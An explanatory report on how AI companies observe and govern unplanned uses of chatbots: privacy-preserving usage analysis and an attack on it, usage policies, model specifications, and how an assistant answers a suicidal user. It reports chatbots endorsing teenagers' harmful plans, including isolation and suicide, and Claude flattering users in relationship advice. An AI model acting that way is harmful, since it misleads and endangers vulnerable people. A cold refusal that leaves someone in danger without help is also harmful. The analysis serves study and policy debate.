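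OpenAI runs its main set of tests on the model alone, without ChatGPT's additional safeguards. This makes the results more useful to an employer who offers a coding assistant built on the same model, since that assistant may also lack those safeguards. But the scores don't show how the model replies under the employer's instructions after four hours of error messages. Testing replies also can't measure how several months of use affect a person. The model might answer the remote worker kindly and correctly, pass the test on every reply, and still gradually take the place of the worker's friends.

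### The privacy cost of looking

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, so searching their conversations intrudes on their privacy even when the purpose is to protect them. In one of Clio's privacy tests, about 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. Summarising reduced that to about 1.5%, and the automated checker found no such information in the final cluster descriptions.

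In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested these protections against an attacker. They ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real chats from a public dataset. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. In up to 65% of cases the attacker learned the target's medical history, and almost every answer the attack produced with confidence was correct. The share of vulnerable chats fell as the dataset grew. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers about several protections it was exploring.

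Anthropic has since had a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London examine the results of its 2026 pilot, and the laboratory identified no users in two weeks. Anthropic also considers planting conversations impractical, because an attacker would not know when a study was sampling and would have to get enough planted conversations into a random sample of enormous traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, may learn a study's details in advance, and that the audit did not consider such an attacker. The laboratory's finding is compatible with theirs, because the laboratory worked from published results and could not tamper with the data. The danger to any one user is probably small at present because the attack is laborious, but Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

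Stronger privacy protections also make rare uses harder to find. After the audit, Anthropic decided to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies, which protects people with unusual problems but makes those problems less likely to appear in the results.

A company can notice slow harms only by connecting one person's conversations over time. OpenAI already does this with "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise danger that emerges gradually or lies within otherwise ordinary conversations, but it uses them only for self-harm and harm to others. Extending them to emotional reliance might catch relational drift, but it would also mean keeping notes on how lonely somebody is. OpenAI made a similar trade-off over human review in 2025. Staff could report imminent threats to other people to the police, but the company did not refer cases of self-harm, out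 of respect for users' privacy.

### Where developers cannot look

This research largely leaves out workplace tools. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their published results, and the 2026 pilot left out Team and Enterprise accounts, as well as API accounts, which companies use to connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic does run Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but not on certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, whose conversations it doesn't store.

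The employer might have its own logs, but it would have trouble searching them without exposing individuals. A firm with 2,000 programmers would rarely have enough suicidal messages to fill a cluster of 50, and with a lower minimum, managers could guess who had written them. Employees would have good reason to object. If the contracts allow it, a vendor that serves hundreds of employers could instead have software count such messages as they arrive, keep only the running total and none of the text, and pool the totals so that no firm sees its own. The pooled total would show whether the use is common.

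Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot see how people use downloaded copies or correct those copies, so they have to do most of their hazard analysis before release. After release, they can still read public forums, invite reports and ask companies that build on their models what they have noticed.

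## What usage policies permit, restrict and leave unsaid

A developer that can't see how people use its model can still set rules for its use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish usage policies, which state what people may use their models for and under what conditions, and Microsoft puts similar rules in its terms of use. These documents are the closest thing most AI products have to an official list of permitted uses. Companies therefore cite them when they argue that a user misused their products, as OpenAI did in its answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents.

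### From approved applications to general rules

OpenAI used to review its customers' applications one at a time, and the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) records how it stopped. In February 2021 the company made clear that nobody could use its models to build tweet or Instagram generators. It added detailed case-by-case requirements that March, and by November it had a list of uses it would almost always approve. In October 2022 it let businesses launch products without waiting for approval, provided they followed its policies. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would look for violations with automated and manual checks.

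Under the old registration system, OpenAI had a list of what its customers had built and could ask the maker of a health app who checked the answers. Both would still be useful today. But businesses registered only the uses they had planned, so OpenAI could not have learned from the registrations that a programmer might mention suicide to a coding assistant.

### How four companies treat support, medicine and law

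OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December of that year. Microsoft last updated its terms for the consumer version of Copilot in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

The first three documents consist mostly of prohibitions, so a use they don't mention is allowed. All three prohibit using the models to facilitate self-harm. Anthropic counts asking for suicide methods as a violation, so a person in crisis can break the policy by asking about them. Some other uses are allowed under certain conditions, mostly those involving professional advice or decisions about people.

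| Company | Emotional support | Medical advice | Legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | not mentioned | a tool may give others tailored advice that requires a licence only if a licensed professional is appropriately involved | same rule |
| Anthropic | not mentioned, unless it amounts to assessing or treating a mental health condition | a qualified person must review a recommendation about an individual; general information is exempt | same rule, which also covers documents for a person to sign or file |
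| Google | not mentioned | forbidden to businesses that use the Gemini API; Google also warns against relying on it | no specific ban; Google warns against relying on it |
| Microsoft (consumer Copilot) | only a general warning not to rely on Copilot for important advice | same warning | same warning |

Google bans medical advice in separate terms for businesses that connect its Gemini models to their own software. These terms, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), also bar use in clinical practice. Another version keeps the ban and makes the business responsible for choosing suitable safety settings.

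The conditions depend on whether a profession normally gives the advice, and much less on how badly the advice could turn out. If a product built on Claude tells a woman how to contest her dismissal, a qualified person must check the advice first, but no check is required if it tells her to leave her husband. This distinction has a sensible basis in licensing laws, which cover medicine and law but not comforting a friend. But it leaves almost no rules for the conversations in which people come to depend on a chatbot.

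One restriction could get in the way of protecting people at work. OpenAI forbids using its services to infer a person's emotions in workplaces and schools, "except when necessary for medical or safety reasons". Anthropic bans emotion recognition systems, with a similar exception. An employer could rely on the exception to detect suicidal messages sent to its coding assistant. The exception would less clearly cover software that tracked whether a remote worker was growing lonelier or more attached to the assistant.

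### Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses

In September 2023 Anthropic required businesses that used its models for consumer legal, medical or financial advice to tell customers about the AI and have a qualified professional review the content. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) made high-risk uses a separate category. In a later update Anthropic explained that the requirements applied to output for consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

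The November 2026 text replaces seven broad categories with eleven more specific areas, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The new areas are legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. The policy also adds rules for hardware that Claude controls, such as drones and surgical instruments.

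When someone uses Claude to make a recommendation in one of the eleven areas, a qualified person must review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it or is used to carry out a decision. The reviewer needs enough training or experience to judge the output, a licence if the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer "remains responsible" for its accuracy. Whoever receives the advice, or is the subject of the decision, must be told that AI helped produce it.

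Anthropic allows some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a benefit, to be made without prior human review. This exception doesn't cover partial approvals, because the person has still lost something. The rule seems to be based on who a mistake would hurt, since a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

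Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on Claude that gives customers 10,000 individual medicine recommendations a day, and a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each one.

10,000 × 2 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours a day

333 ÷ 8 = about 42 pharmacists working full shifts

Customers would also have to wait for every answer. The requirement suits services where a professional approves AI drafts, but it comes close to banning live medical chat.

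#### Whether the rules cover ordinary chats

Anthropic's policy applies to everyone who submits inputs, including people on Claude.ai and customers of products that integrate Claude. But the review requirement applies to people who use Claude to provide a recommendation. A man who asks Claude.ai about his own prescription is receiving a recommendation, so on the most natural reading he breaks no rule. The policy doesn't treat Anthropic as a user either, although Anthropic runs Claude.ai. A pharmacist would have to review the answer if the man asked the pharmacy's chatbot, but not if he asked Claude.ai.

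A wrong dose from Claude.ai is just as dangerous as one from a pharmacy. Anthropic could fairly point out that people expect a pharmacist to stand behind a pharmacy's advice, whereas visitors to Claude.ai know they are asking a machine. Still, Anthropic requires businesses to have a trained person answer for the advice, as a doctor does for an off-label prescription, but does not promise its own customers such a person.

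Unplanned uses make the rule harder to apply. If the office worker asks a Claude-based productivity tool whether two medicines generally interact, Anthropic exempts the answer as general information. But if the worker lists their doses and symptoms and the tool suggests skipping tonight's tablet, the reply fits Anthropic's definition of a medical recommendation. The employer supplied the tool but never set out to provide medical advice. The policy's text can be read to mean either that the employer has broken it without knowing or that it doesn't cover recommendations nobody planned.

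Anthropic's medical category includes assessing a mental health condition, and a good reply to the programmer's suicidal message may include asking whether they are in immediate danger. Read literally, the policy could require a qualified person to approve that question before the programmer saw it. Anthropic can't have meant that, because the delay could be fatal.

The policy separately requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. This rule covers chatbots that talk to "external users", so it seems to exclude an employer's own staff, though most programmers would presumably know that a coding assistant is AI.

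### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its separate product rules with a single set. The new rules forbade the "provision of tailored advice" in fields that require a licence, such as law and medicine, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Many people on X concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering legal and medical questions. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* corrected the rumour, and the law firm Baker Donelson told clients that the tools would work as before. In December another law firm, KJK (2025), still described the rule as a ban on personalised advice.

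The line was already in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October 2025, which the software company Databricks keeps on its documentation site.

People were wrong about what ChatGPT would do, but the rule's wording gave them some reason to be confused about what it forbade. The word "provision" doesn't indicate who provides the advice. When a tenant asked ChatGPT how to answer an eviction notice and got tailored advice without a lawyer's involvement, the tenant had arguably broken the rule. But the policy governs customers' conduct, and OpenAI sets out in other documents how its models should behave, so the tenant could break the rule and still get a full answer.

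The November 2026 wording fixes much of this. OpenAI now forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional, and claiming that the AI holds a licence, so the tenant does not violate the policy. The earlier wording may still matter in the suits over medical advice, if the conversations took place while it was in force.

A business that offers a general assistant is at greater risk, because the tool may give tailored medical advice whenever an employee asks for it, even if nobody built it for that. OpenAI presumably wrote its rule with purpose-built advice tools in mind, but the rule can apply even if the business didn't intend the advice. The policy binds OpenAI's customers but not OpenAI, which offers the public a product that answers health questions.

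OpenAI separately forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, law, employment and housing. Its rule is looser than Anthropic's because it doesn't require the reviewer to be qualified or the person affected to be told that AI was involved. But it covers actions as well as decisions, so it would apply to an agent that submits somebody's insurance claim by itself.

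### How a rule takes effect

A company first needs people to accept its terms. Anthropic has one contract for individuals on its Free, Pro and Max plans and another for businesses. Claude Code can fall under either. If the programmer's assistant runs on Claude, the employer accepted the business contract. The programmer may never have seen the usage policy, although Anthropic applies it to end users too. In practice, Anthropic can suspend the employer's account but has little direct power over the programmer.

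Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of API traffic for violations such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous content, with manual checks on projects that repeatedly look suspicious. Its examples don't include medical advice. Anthropic's safeguards block some replies as the model produces them, but the company tells users that a blocked reply doesn't by itself mean they broke a rule. Security researchers and biologists can apply for looser safeguards.

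This kind of detection works best when the violation is in the text, as with a request for a phishing email. But software can't tell whether a pharmacist read a reply before the pharmacy's customer did, because that review happens outside the conversation. The conditions on high-risk uses are therefore among the hardest rules to enforce. A company would have to audit its customers or wait for a complaint to learn that one of them had ignored the conditions.

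The penalties increase by degrees. Google notifies people of confirmed violations and may restrict their accounts after repeated ones, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Google and OpenAI both accept appeals. Anthropic may warn customers, limit their use, or suspend or end their access. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to take these steps only when it learned of a violation, but can now act if it suspects one. Suspicion is a reasonable basis for a warning, but a suspension on the same basis is harder to justify, especially if the suspicious message came from somebody in distress who may lose the only thing they were talking to.

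Enforcement can also extend beyond a user's account to a police report. On 26 September 2026, according to an arrest report, a Florida woman told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them and reported them to the police, and she faced a felony charge by 30 September. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary". Anthropic's privacy policy allows such disclosures to prevent serious harm, and an explicit threat followed by news of a gun is a strong case for one. But people who use a chatbot as a diary probably don't expect a stranger to read their messages.

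None of the policies includes figures on how often the company imposes penalties. Some companies publish counts of banned accounts elsewhere, but these wouldn't reveal much about unplanned uses, because most of the bans might concern spam, fraud or customers in unsupported countries. To judge the high-risk rules, an outsider would need to know how many businesses the company had checked, how many had a qualified reviewer, and what happened to those that didn't. The share of appeals that succeeded would also give a rough idea of how often the company punishes the wrong people.

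OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" without defining the term, which could discourage outside checks. The rule is probably not aimed at an employer that types a few suicidal messages into its own assistant to see how it replies, but it might be aimed at a researcher who does the same to a hundred companies' assistants.

### Use restrictions on downloadable models

Developers that release a model for download can restrict its use in the licence. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers a set of models for building health software. It forbids people to use the models for listed purposes or to let anyone else do so. The ban also covers derivatives, which are models made from the originals.

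As written, the licence applies more widely than a chatbot's rules, but it is harder to enforce. When someone runs a copy on their own computer, the developer has no conversations to scan and no account to suspend. It might learn of a violation only from a victim or a journalist. Then it would have to find out who was responsible, show that the licence bound this person, and perhaps sue in another country. Someone who got an altered copy from a stranger may never have accepted any terms. Even if the developer won the case, other people would still have their copies.

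Licence restrictions on a freely released model have some effect on a hospital, because its lawyers will read the licence and it has a reputation and money to lose. They work much less well on an anonymous hobbyist who removes the model's safety training and offers the result as a therapist. A developer that expects such users can't rely on the licence to control them, so it has to decide before release whether the model is safe enough to give away.

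### The companies' case for broad permission

OpenAI writes that it assumes the best of its users and that people should be able to make decisions about their own lives. It expects people to find new uses all the time, and says it revises its rules partly to keep them from becoming too restrictive. Anthropic stresses that its policy concerns how people use its products and doesn't exclude any industry as such.

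A good argument for this approach, similar to the one against broad liability, is that banning a whole subject would stop many good conversations to prevent a few bad ones. If OpenAI banned every question about medicines, the office worker with no pharmacist to ask would have to guess. A list of approved uses would also exclude everything its writers hadn't thought of, including the holiday planning and email sorting that people found they could do with Claude Code.

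Conditions can also put a duty on whoever is able to carry it out. A pharmacy, for example, employs pharmacists and knows its customers, while Anthropic does neither. Brenda Leong, a lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI was shifting responsibility to users, but she also thought people bore some responsibility for understanding that a machine isn't their doctor, lawyer or mother.

This argument is strongest for businesses, which can read a contract and hire a reviewer, and weaker for people using a chatbot on their own. Users can take some responsibility for what they ask, but they often ask because they don't know the subject, so they usually can't judge whether the answer is sound.

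### Whether the rules reduce risk or shift blame

Critics regard usage policies largely as a way for companies to protect themselves. Baker Donelson read OpenAI's 2025 revision mainly as an attempt to limit liability for the model's output. A rule written for that reason may still reduce harm, so it is more useful to ask whether people know the rule, whether the company enforces it in the product, and whether the company's marketing contradicts it.

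| Rule | Do people know it? | Does the product enforce it? | Does marketing contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bans on facilitating self-harm | easy to guess | partly, through training and detection software | no |
| Anthropic's review of high-risk recommendations | businesses should; the people they advise probably don't | no, since the review takes place elsewhere | not obviously |
| OpenAI's licensed-advice rule | many people misunderstood it in 2025 | ChatGPT kept answering | it did under the 2025 wording; less so now |
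| Google's ban on medical advice through its API | businesses accept it with the terms | not among Google's examples of automated checks | not obviously |
| Microsoft's "entertainment purposes only" | little noticed until 2026 | no, Copilot answers serious questions | yes |

Microsoft's rule is the worst because it applies the broadest disclaimer to the people least able to check an answer. The terms describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and tell people not to rely on it for important advice. Office Watch explains that this line applies to individuals and not to business customers. The idea goes back to Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, which told people not to use those services for advice of any kind. Windows Latest (2026) reports that Reddit users spotted the line in the Copilot terms. Microsoft replied that April that Copilot was for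 all kinds of use, and it confirmed to ITPro that the wording needed updating.

Microsoft had advertised Copilot as a "trusted advisor", and its own researchers had found that advice was the second most common thing people wanted from it. Users who believed the advertisement would ignore the disclaimer, which would give anyone who accepted it little reason to use the product. The disclaimer could help Microsoft in court, but it seems unlikely to prevent an injury.

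Anthropic's review requirement also makes somebody else responsible, but it reduces risk when businesses comply, because the review would catch some wrong doses and unfair rejections. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many businesses follow it. If Anthropic checked a sample of its medical and legal customers each year and published the results, critics would have less reason to call the rule a liability shield.

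OpenAI's 2026 rewording is also an improvement because it places the duty on the business that offers the advice. A sick person who asks a question can't reasonably be expected to have a doctor present.

The bans on facilitating self-harm are useful against someone who runs a website encouraging suicide, but they do much less for a suicidal user, who won't be deterred by the threat of losing an account. The programmer needs a good reply, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies don't tell an employer what its assistant should say.

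## How a model should respond outside its assigned task

An assistant's reply to a suicidal programmer depends mainly on how the developer trained the model and what instructions the deployer added. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic does so in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. These documents are separate from the companies' usage policies, which tell people how to behave. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, which cover requests that a deployer's instructions don't mention.

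### How training and instructions combine

Suppose the employer's assistant runs on an OpenAI model. The programmer's message then goes through roughly these steps:

1. Months earlier, training gave the model habits, such as answering distress with sympathy and declining to describe suicide methods.
2. The product assembles the text the model will read. It includes the employer's instructions about code style and security, the conversation so far, and the output of any tools, such as error logs.
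3. The model works out which instructions apply. It should ignore any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction or that a later one has replaced.
4. The model writes a reply. Separate safety software may then check or block it.

The employer's instructions are therefore only part of the model's input. They can't remove its ability to talk about suicide, and if they don't mention the subject, the model responds based on its training.

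A coding session makes the third step harder. Programmers routinely write about killing processes and orphaned children, and a file of test data for a health app may contain the words "I want to die". OpenAI tells its models to treat quoted text and tool output as information with no authority, but a model still has to notice when users are speaking for themselves. In a long session, the model may also lose an earlier hint. ChatGPT, for example, drops the oldest and least relevant parts of a conversation once it is too long for the model to process.

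Training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour, either. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2026 text that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

### What a deployer may restrict under OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions at five levels in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. From highest to lowest, they are root rules, OpenAI's system rules, the deployer's instructions (OpenAI calls the deployer a "developer"), the user's instructions, and guidelines. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them. A model may drop guidelines when the context suggests it should. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found this order essentially unchanged.

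OpenAI gives deployers a lot of freedom, reasoning that those who restrict users too heavily will lose out to competitors. This makes sense for a shopping app, whose users can easily switch to another one. But a programmer can't easily replace a coding assistant that their employer chose and bought, and the employer may never find out that the assistant gave someone a bad answer.

In one example in the 2025 text, a user asks a recipe app for the latest sports news, and the approved reply is that the assistant's expertise is cooking. The deployer had not forbidden sports, but OpenAI considers the question against the spirit of its instructions. A coding assistant could presumably decline a question about football on the same grounds.

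OpenAI treats safety information differently, but it promises "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other companies and the administrators of workplace ChatGPT subscriptions to offer the same access, but doesn't require them to, because that access "may not make sense in all cases". The promise is part of the Spec's red-line principles, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in 2026.

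The programmer may still be protected by other rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists trying to prevent imminent harm and not encouraging self-harm among the rules that deployers can't override. Supporting users in mental health discussions is a separate, user-level default, which a deployer can switch off. If this ranking still holds, an employer may tell its assistant not to discuss feelings but can't tell it to ignore someone who is about to die. This is somewhat uncertain because the 2026 revision puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm when it explains what root rules are for. Mowshowitz disliked that change but thought most of the key elements were still there.

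The programmer's employer gave instructions only about code. A deployer must explicitly override a user-level default, so on a strict reading, the default of supporting the user still applies. A model that has learned from the recipe example might still treat the message as off-topic. The better reading is that the recipe example is about what a user can ask for, while the mental health default is OpenAI's own instruction, which an employer doesn't cancel by not mentioning it.

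OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new text warns that a model which follows instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", and unplanned uses fit that description. It also warns against models privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that acting with care, one of the five values, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms.

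Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A despairing message sent to a coding assistant would be a good example of a difficult case, because the instruction to stay on task conflicts with the default of supporting the user.

### What Claude's constitution guarantees users

Anthropic's constitution relies more on character and judgment than the Model Spec, which consists mainly of principles and rules, but the two work similarly in practice. A deployer can narrow Claude's job, and Claude should follow an odd restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. When the deployer's instructions don't cover a request, Claude should lean towards helping, within the spirit of those instructions.

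Deployers can limit what Claude helps with, but they can't make it work against its users. Whatever its instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so they can look elsewhere. When a life is at risk, it should point them to emergency services or give basic safety information. These protections apply in every product, including an employer's internal tool, so the programmer has a clearer guarantee from Anthropic than from OpenAI.

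The guarantee also covers little. The assistant must tell the programmer about a crisis line, but it doesn't have to be kind or stay in the conversation. If the programmer were miserable about a break-up but in no danger, the employer could limit Claude to discussing code, and Claude would only have to say that it couldn't help.

The office worker who asks about two medicines is in a similar position. A deployer may limit its productivity tool to office work, but the tool should then tell the worker it can't answer, so that they can ask a pharmacist. If the worker has already taken both medicines and is struggling to breathe, the tool should give an emergency number despite the restriction.

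### Four replies to the programmer

The assistant might refuse, saying that it only helps with code. This keeps it within the job the employer gave it. It also spares the programmer amateur counselling and keeps them from typing more secrets into a tool whose logs a manager might read. But someone who has just mentioned suicide is left without support, and the release is still failing. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm appears to forbid this reply if the danger is immediate. Claude's constitution forbids it whenever life is at risk, because it doesn't point the programmer to anyone who can help.

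The assistant might give only a referral, such as the number of a crisis line. This directs the programmer to trained people and gives the model few chances to make a mistake. It is the minimum that Anthropic requires, and it probably satisfies OpenAI's rule on imminent harm too. But the assistant may not know which country the programmer is in, and a wrong number is worse than a general suggestion to call the local emergency services. Some people will also feel dismissed if they get only a number, and close the window.

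A third possibility is for the assistant to offer brief support and then refer the programmer to other help. It would stop discussing the bug, acknowledge what the programmer said, and ask whether they are in immediate danger. It would suggest contacting a crisis line and someone they trust, and stay available while they decided what to do. It could also offer to roll back the release and write a handover note for a colleague, which a crisis line can't do. If the programmer can't face the failing release, that offer might help as much as sympathy. This reply fits OpenAI's mental health default and Anthropic's preference for helping when instructions don't address a request.

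Finally, the assistant might engage fully and talk for as long as the programmer wants. This could help someone who has nobody else awake to talk to. It also gives the model many more chances to say something harmful, and it could delay a call to someone who can help more. Weekly conversations like this can lead to relational drift. Anthropic's constitution permits Claude to support someone who relies on it emotionally while helping them find other support. OpenAI also wants its models to support people's real-world relationships, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. Neither company appears to require a coding assistant to act as a counsellor, and a deployer may forbid it.

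| Reply | Whom it helps | Whom it may harm | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | an employer that wants a tool only for code | a person in danger who gets no help | appears to forbid it when harm is imminent | forbids it when life is at risk |
| refer only | people willing to contact a crisis line | people who feel dismissed and stop talking | probably meets the minimum | meets the minimum |
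| brief support, then refer | most people in distress, including those unsure about calling | people for whom the model misjudges the danger | fits the default, unless the deployer overrides it | fits the default, unless the deployer restricts it |
| engage fully | people with nobody else to talk to | people who come to rely on it or delay getting help | allowed, but not required | allowed, but not required |

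Brief support followed by a referral is the best default. The employer loses perhaps ten minutes of the assistant's time, and the programmer gets some help whether or not they make the call. The main weakness is that the assistant has to judge how serious the danger is. It should ask when it isn't sure, because somebody may die if it underestimates the danger, whereas overestimating it only means an unnecessary question for a tired programmer who was joking.

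The assistant should not contact the programmer's manager on its own initiative in any of these replies, even if it has access to the company's email. The 2025 Spec limits a model to an agreed scope of action, with no exception for steps that seem to be in the user's best interest. In a related example, a model may advise a user on a difficult situation with a peer but must never message that peer by itself. The assistant should not message the manager even when a life may be at risk, because it could be wrong about the danger, the manager could be part of the problem, and employees who heard about the message would stop telling the assistant anything.

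### Whether an abrupt refusal can itself injure

Another argument against refusing, besides the help that the programmer misses, is that a sudden refusal can itself do harm. Ni and Yang (2025) call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, a conceptual paper that proposes an explanation and a remedy but tests neither.

Ni and Yang compare a chatbot's abrupt switch to a safety script with a therapist's abandonment of a client. A person who confides in a chatbot and gets sympathetic answers begins to feel safe. If a safety rule then makes the chatbot reply with a scripted line and a phone number, the person may feel rejected or ashamed when they most need support, and may be less willing to ask anyone for help afterwards. Therapists regard ending treatment suddenly, without a transition, as abandonment, and their professional ethics forbid it. Ni and Yang accept that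 a chatbot isn't a therapist, since it has no professional accountability and the user has given no informed consent, but they think the sense of rejection can be similar.

Their main illustration is an anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot before a safety warning interrupted the conversation. The post shows that such a reaction can occur, but not how often it occurs, how long it lasts, or whether the person would have been better off if the conversation had continued.

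The argument also applies less directly to the programmer, who has spent four hours on a bug and formed no personal bond with the assistant. A refusal might still hurt, because it can be hard to mention suicide even once. An abrupt refusal to the remote worker who has confided in an assistant every day for months would be much closer to the case Ni and Yang describe.

One proposal is for chatbots to end risky conversations gradually instead of abruptly. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis arose. When it detected a risk, it would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain in plain language that a safety rule might limit the conversation, and offer two to four safe options, such as a breathing exercise, a message to a friend or a call to a helpline. It would make clear that the limit comes from its own design and isn't the person's fault. It would then help the person plan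 the next step and check that the plan suits them.

Much of this is sensible and would improve a reply with little downside. But the full protocol has ten stages, which is too many for somebody in immediate danger. It also ends by inviting the person to come back, which might deepen the reliance that a referral is supposed to reduce. The hypothesis that abrupt refusal causes harm is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by giving one group of consenting users the gradual version and another a short referral, then asking a day later how they felt and whether they had contacted anyone.

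### What happened when a psychiatrist posed as a teenager

A model that continues a conversation may do harm by agreeing with the person. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a small study in *JMIR Mental Health*, Clark (2025) tested ten chatbots by posing as three fictional teenagers. They were a depressed 15-year-old girl who had cut herself off from everyone except her AI friends, a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode, and a 14-year-old boy in trouble with the law.

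Each teenager asked the chatbot to endorse two bad ideas, which gave the chatbots 60 opportunities in all. Clark pressed the chatbots to take a clear position, praised them for being supportive, and counted a reply as an endorsement only if it explicitly supported the idea. Each conversation lasted 15 to 30 minutes.

By Clark's count, the chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32%), although the figures in the study's tables add up to 20. Nine of the ten chatbots supported the girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without talking to any human. Four supported the manic boy's plan to drop out of school, and three approved of the 14-year-old going on a date with a 24-year-old teacher. One endorsed taking a knife to school, and none endorsed using cocaine.

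The girl also asked to "cross over" and join her AI friends in eternity, and three chatbots supported this, apparently without understanding that she meant suicide. Every chatbot responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide. A programmer who types "I won't be around to fix this tomorrow" might therefore get a much worse answer than one who uses the word "suicide".

ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed one idea each, while the two companion chatbots endorsed five and three. But Clark had asked ChatGPT and Gemini to act as therapists, and the other eight were companions or presented themselves as therapists or coaches. None was a coding or office assistant. Clark also chose the chatbots for convenience, tried each scenario once per chatbot and was the only person to score the replies, so another attempt might have produced a different count. The study dates from 2025, and companies have since replaced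 many of the models behind these products. The study is better evidence of a type of failure to test for than of how often current models fail.

### Later tests by OpenAI

More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI retrain GPT-5 in October 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide and from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis. These were difficult prompts, so the remaining 9% failure rate on suicide isn't the rate in ordinary use. But replies about suicide improved the least of the three subjects tested, and a bad answer about suicide can be fatal.

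OpenAI also reported that the model was more than 95% reliable in longer and harder conversations. Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so this is encouraging for someone who mentions despair four hours into one. But a model has much more warning in a long conversation about despair than in a long conversation about memory leaks that includes one sentence about despair.

OpenAI's September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra found no decline from the previous model. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) of OpenAI released a public set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec as a whole. These tests cover text conversations but not yet agents, so they leave out much of what a coding assistant does.

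### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

A reply that correctly recognises distress may still give poor advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) measured how often Claude told people what they wanted to hear and described an attempt to reduce this.

A sample of 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 was filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then identified about 38,000 of these, or 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Purely factual questions didn't count. Of the 38,000 conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

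A second automated check looked for sycophancy. It considered whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total, as a rough calculation shows:

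38,000 × 0.12 × 0.25 = about 1,140 sycophantic conversations about relationships

38,000 × 0.09 = about 3,420 sycophantic conversations in all

Relationships accounted for about a third of the problem. Typically, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic noticed that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But the extra pushback explains very little of the gap. If it had the same effect on every subject, the expected rates would be:

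relationships: 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% = 10.9%

other subjects: 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% = 10.4%

That is a difference of half a percentage point, too small to explain most of the 16-point gap between the relationship rate and the lower overall rate. Anthropic's other suggestion, that Claude gets only one side of the story, seems a better explanation.

#### How Anthropic retrained the model

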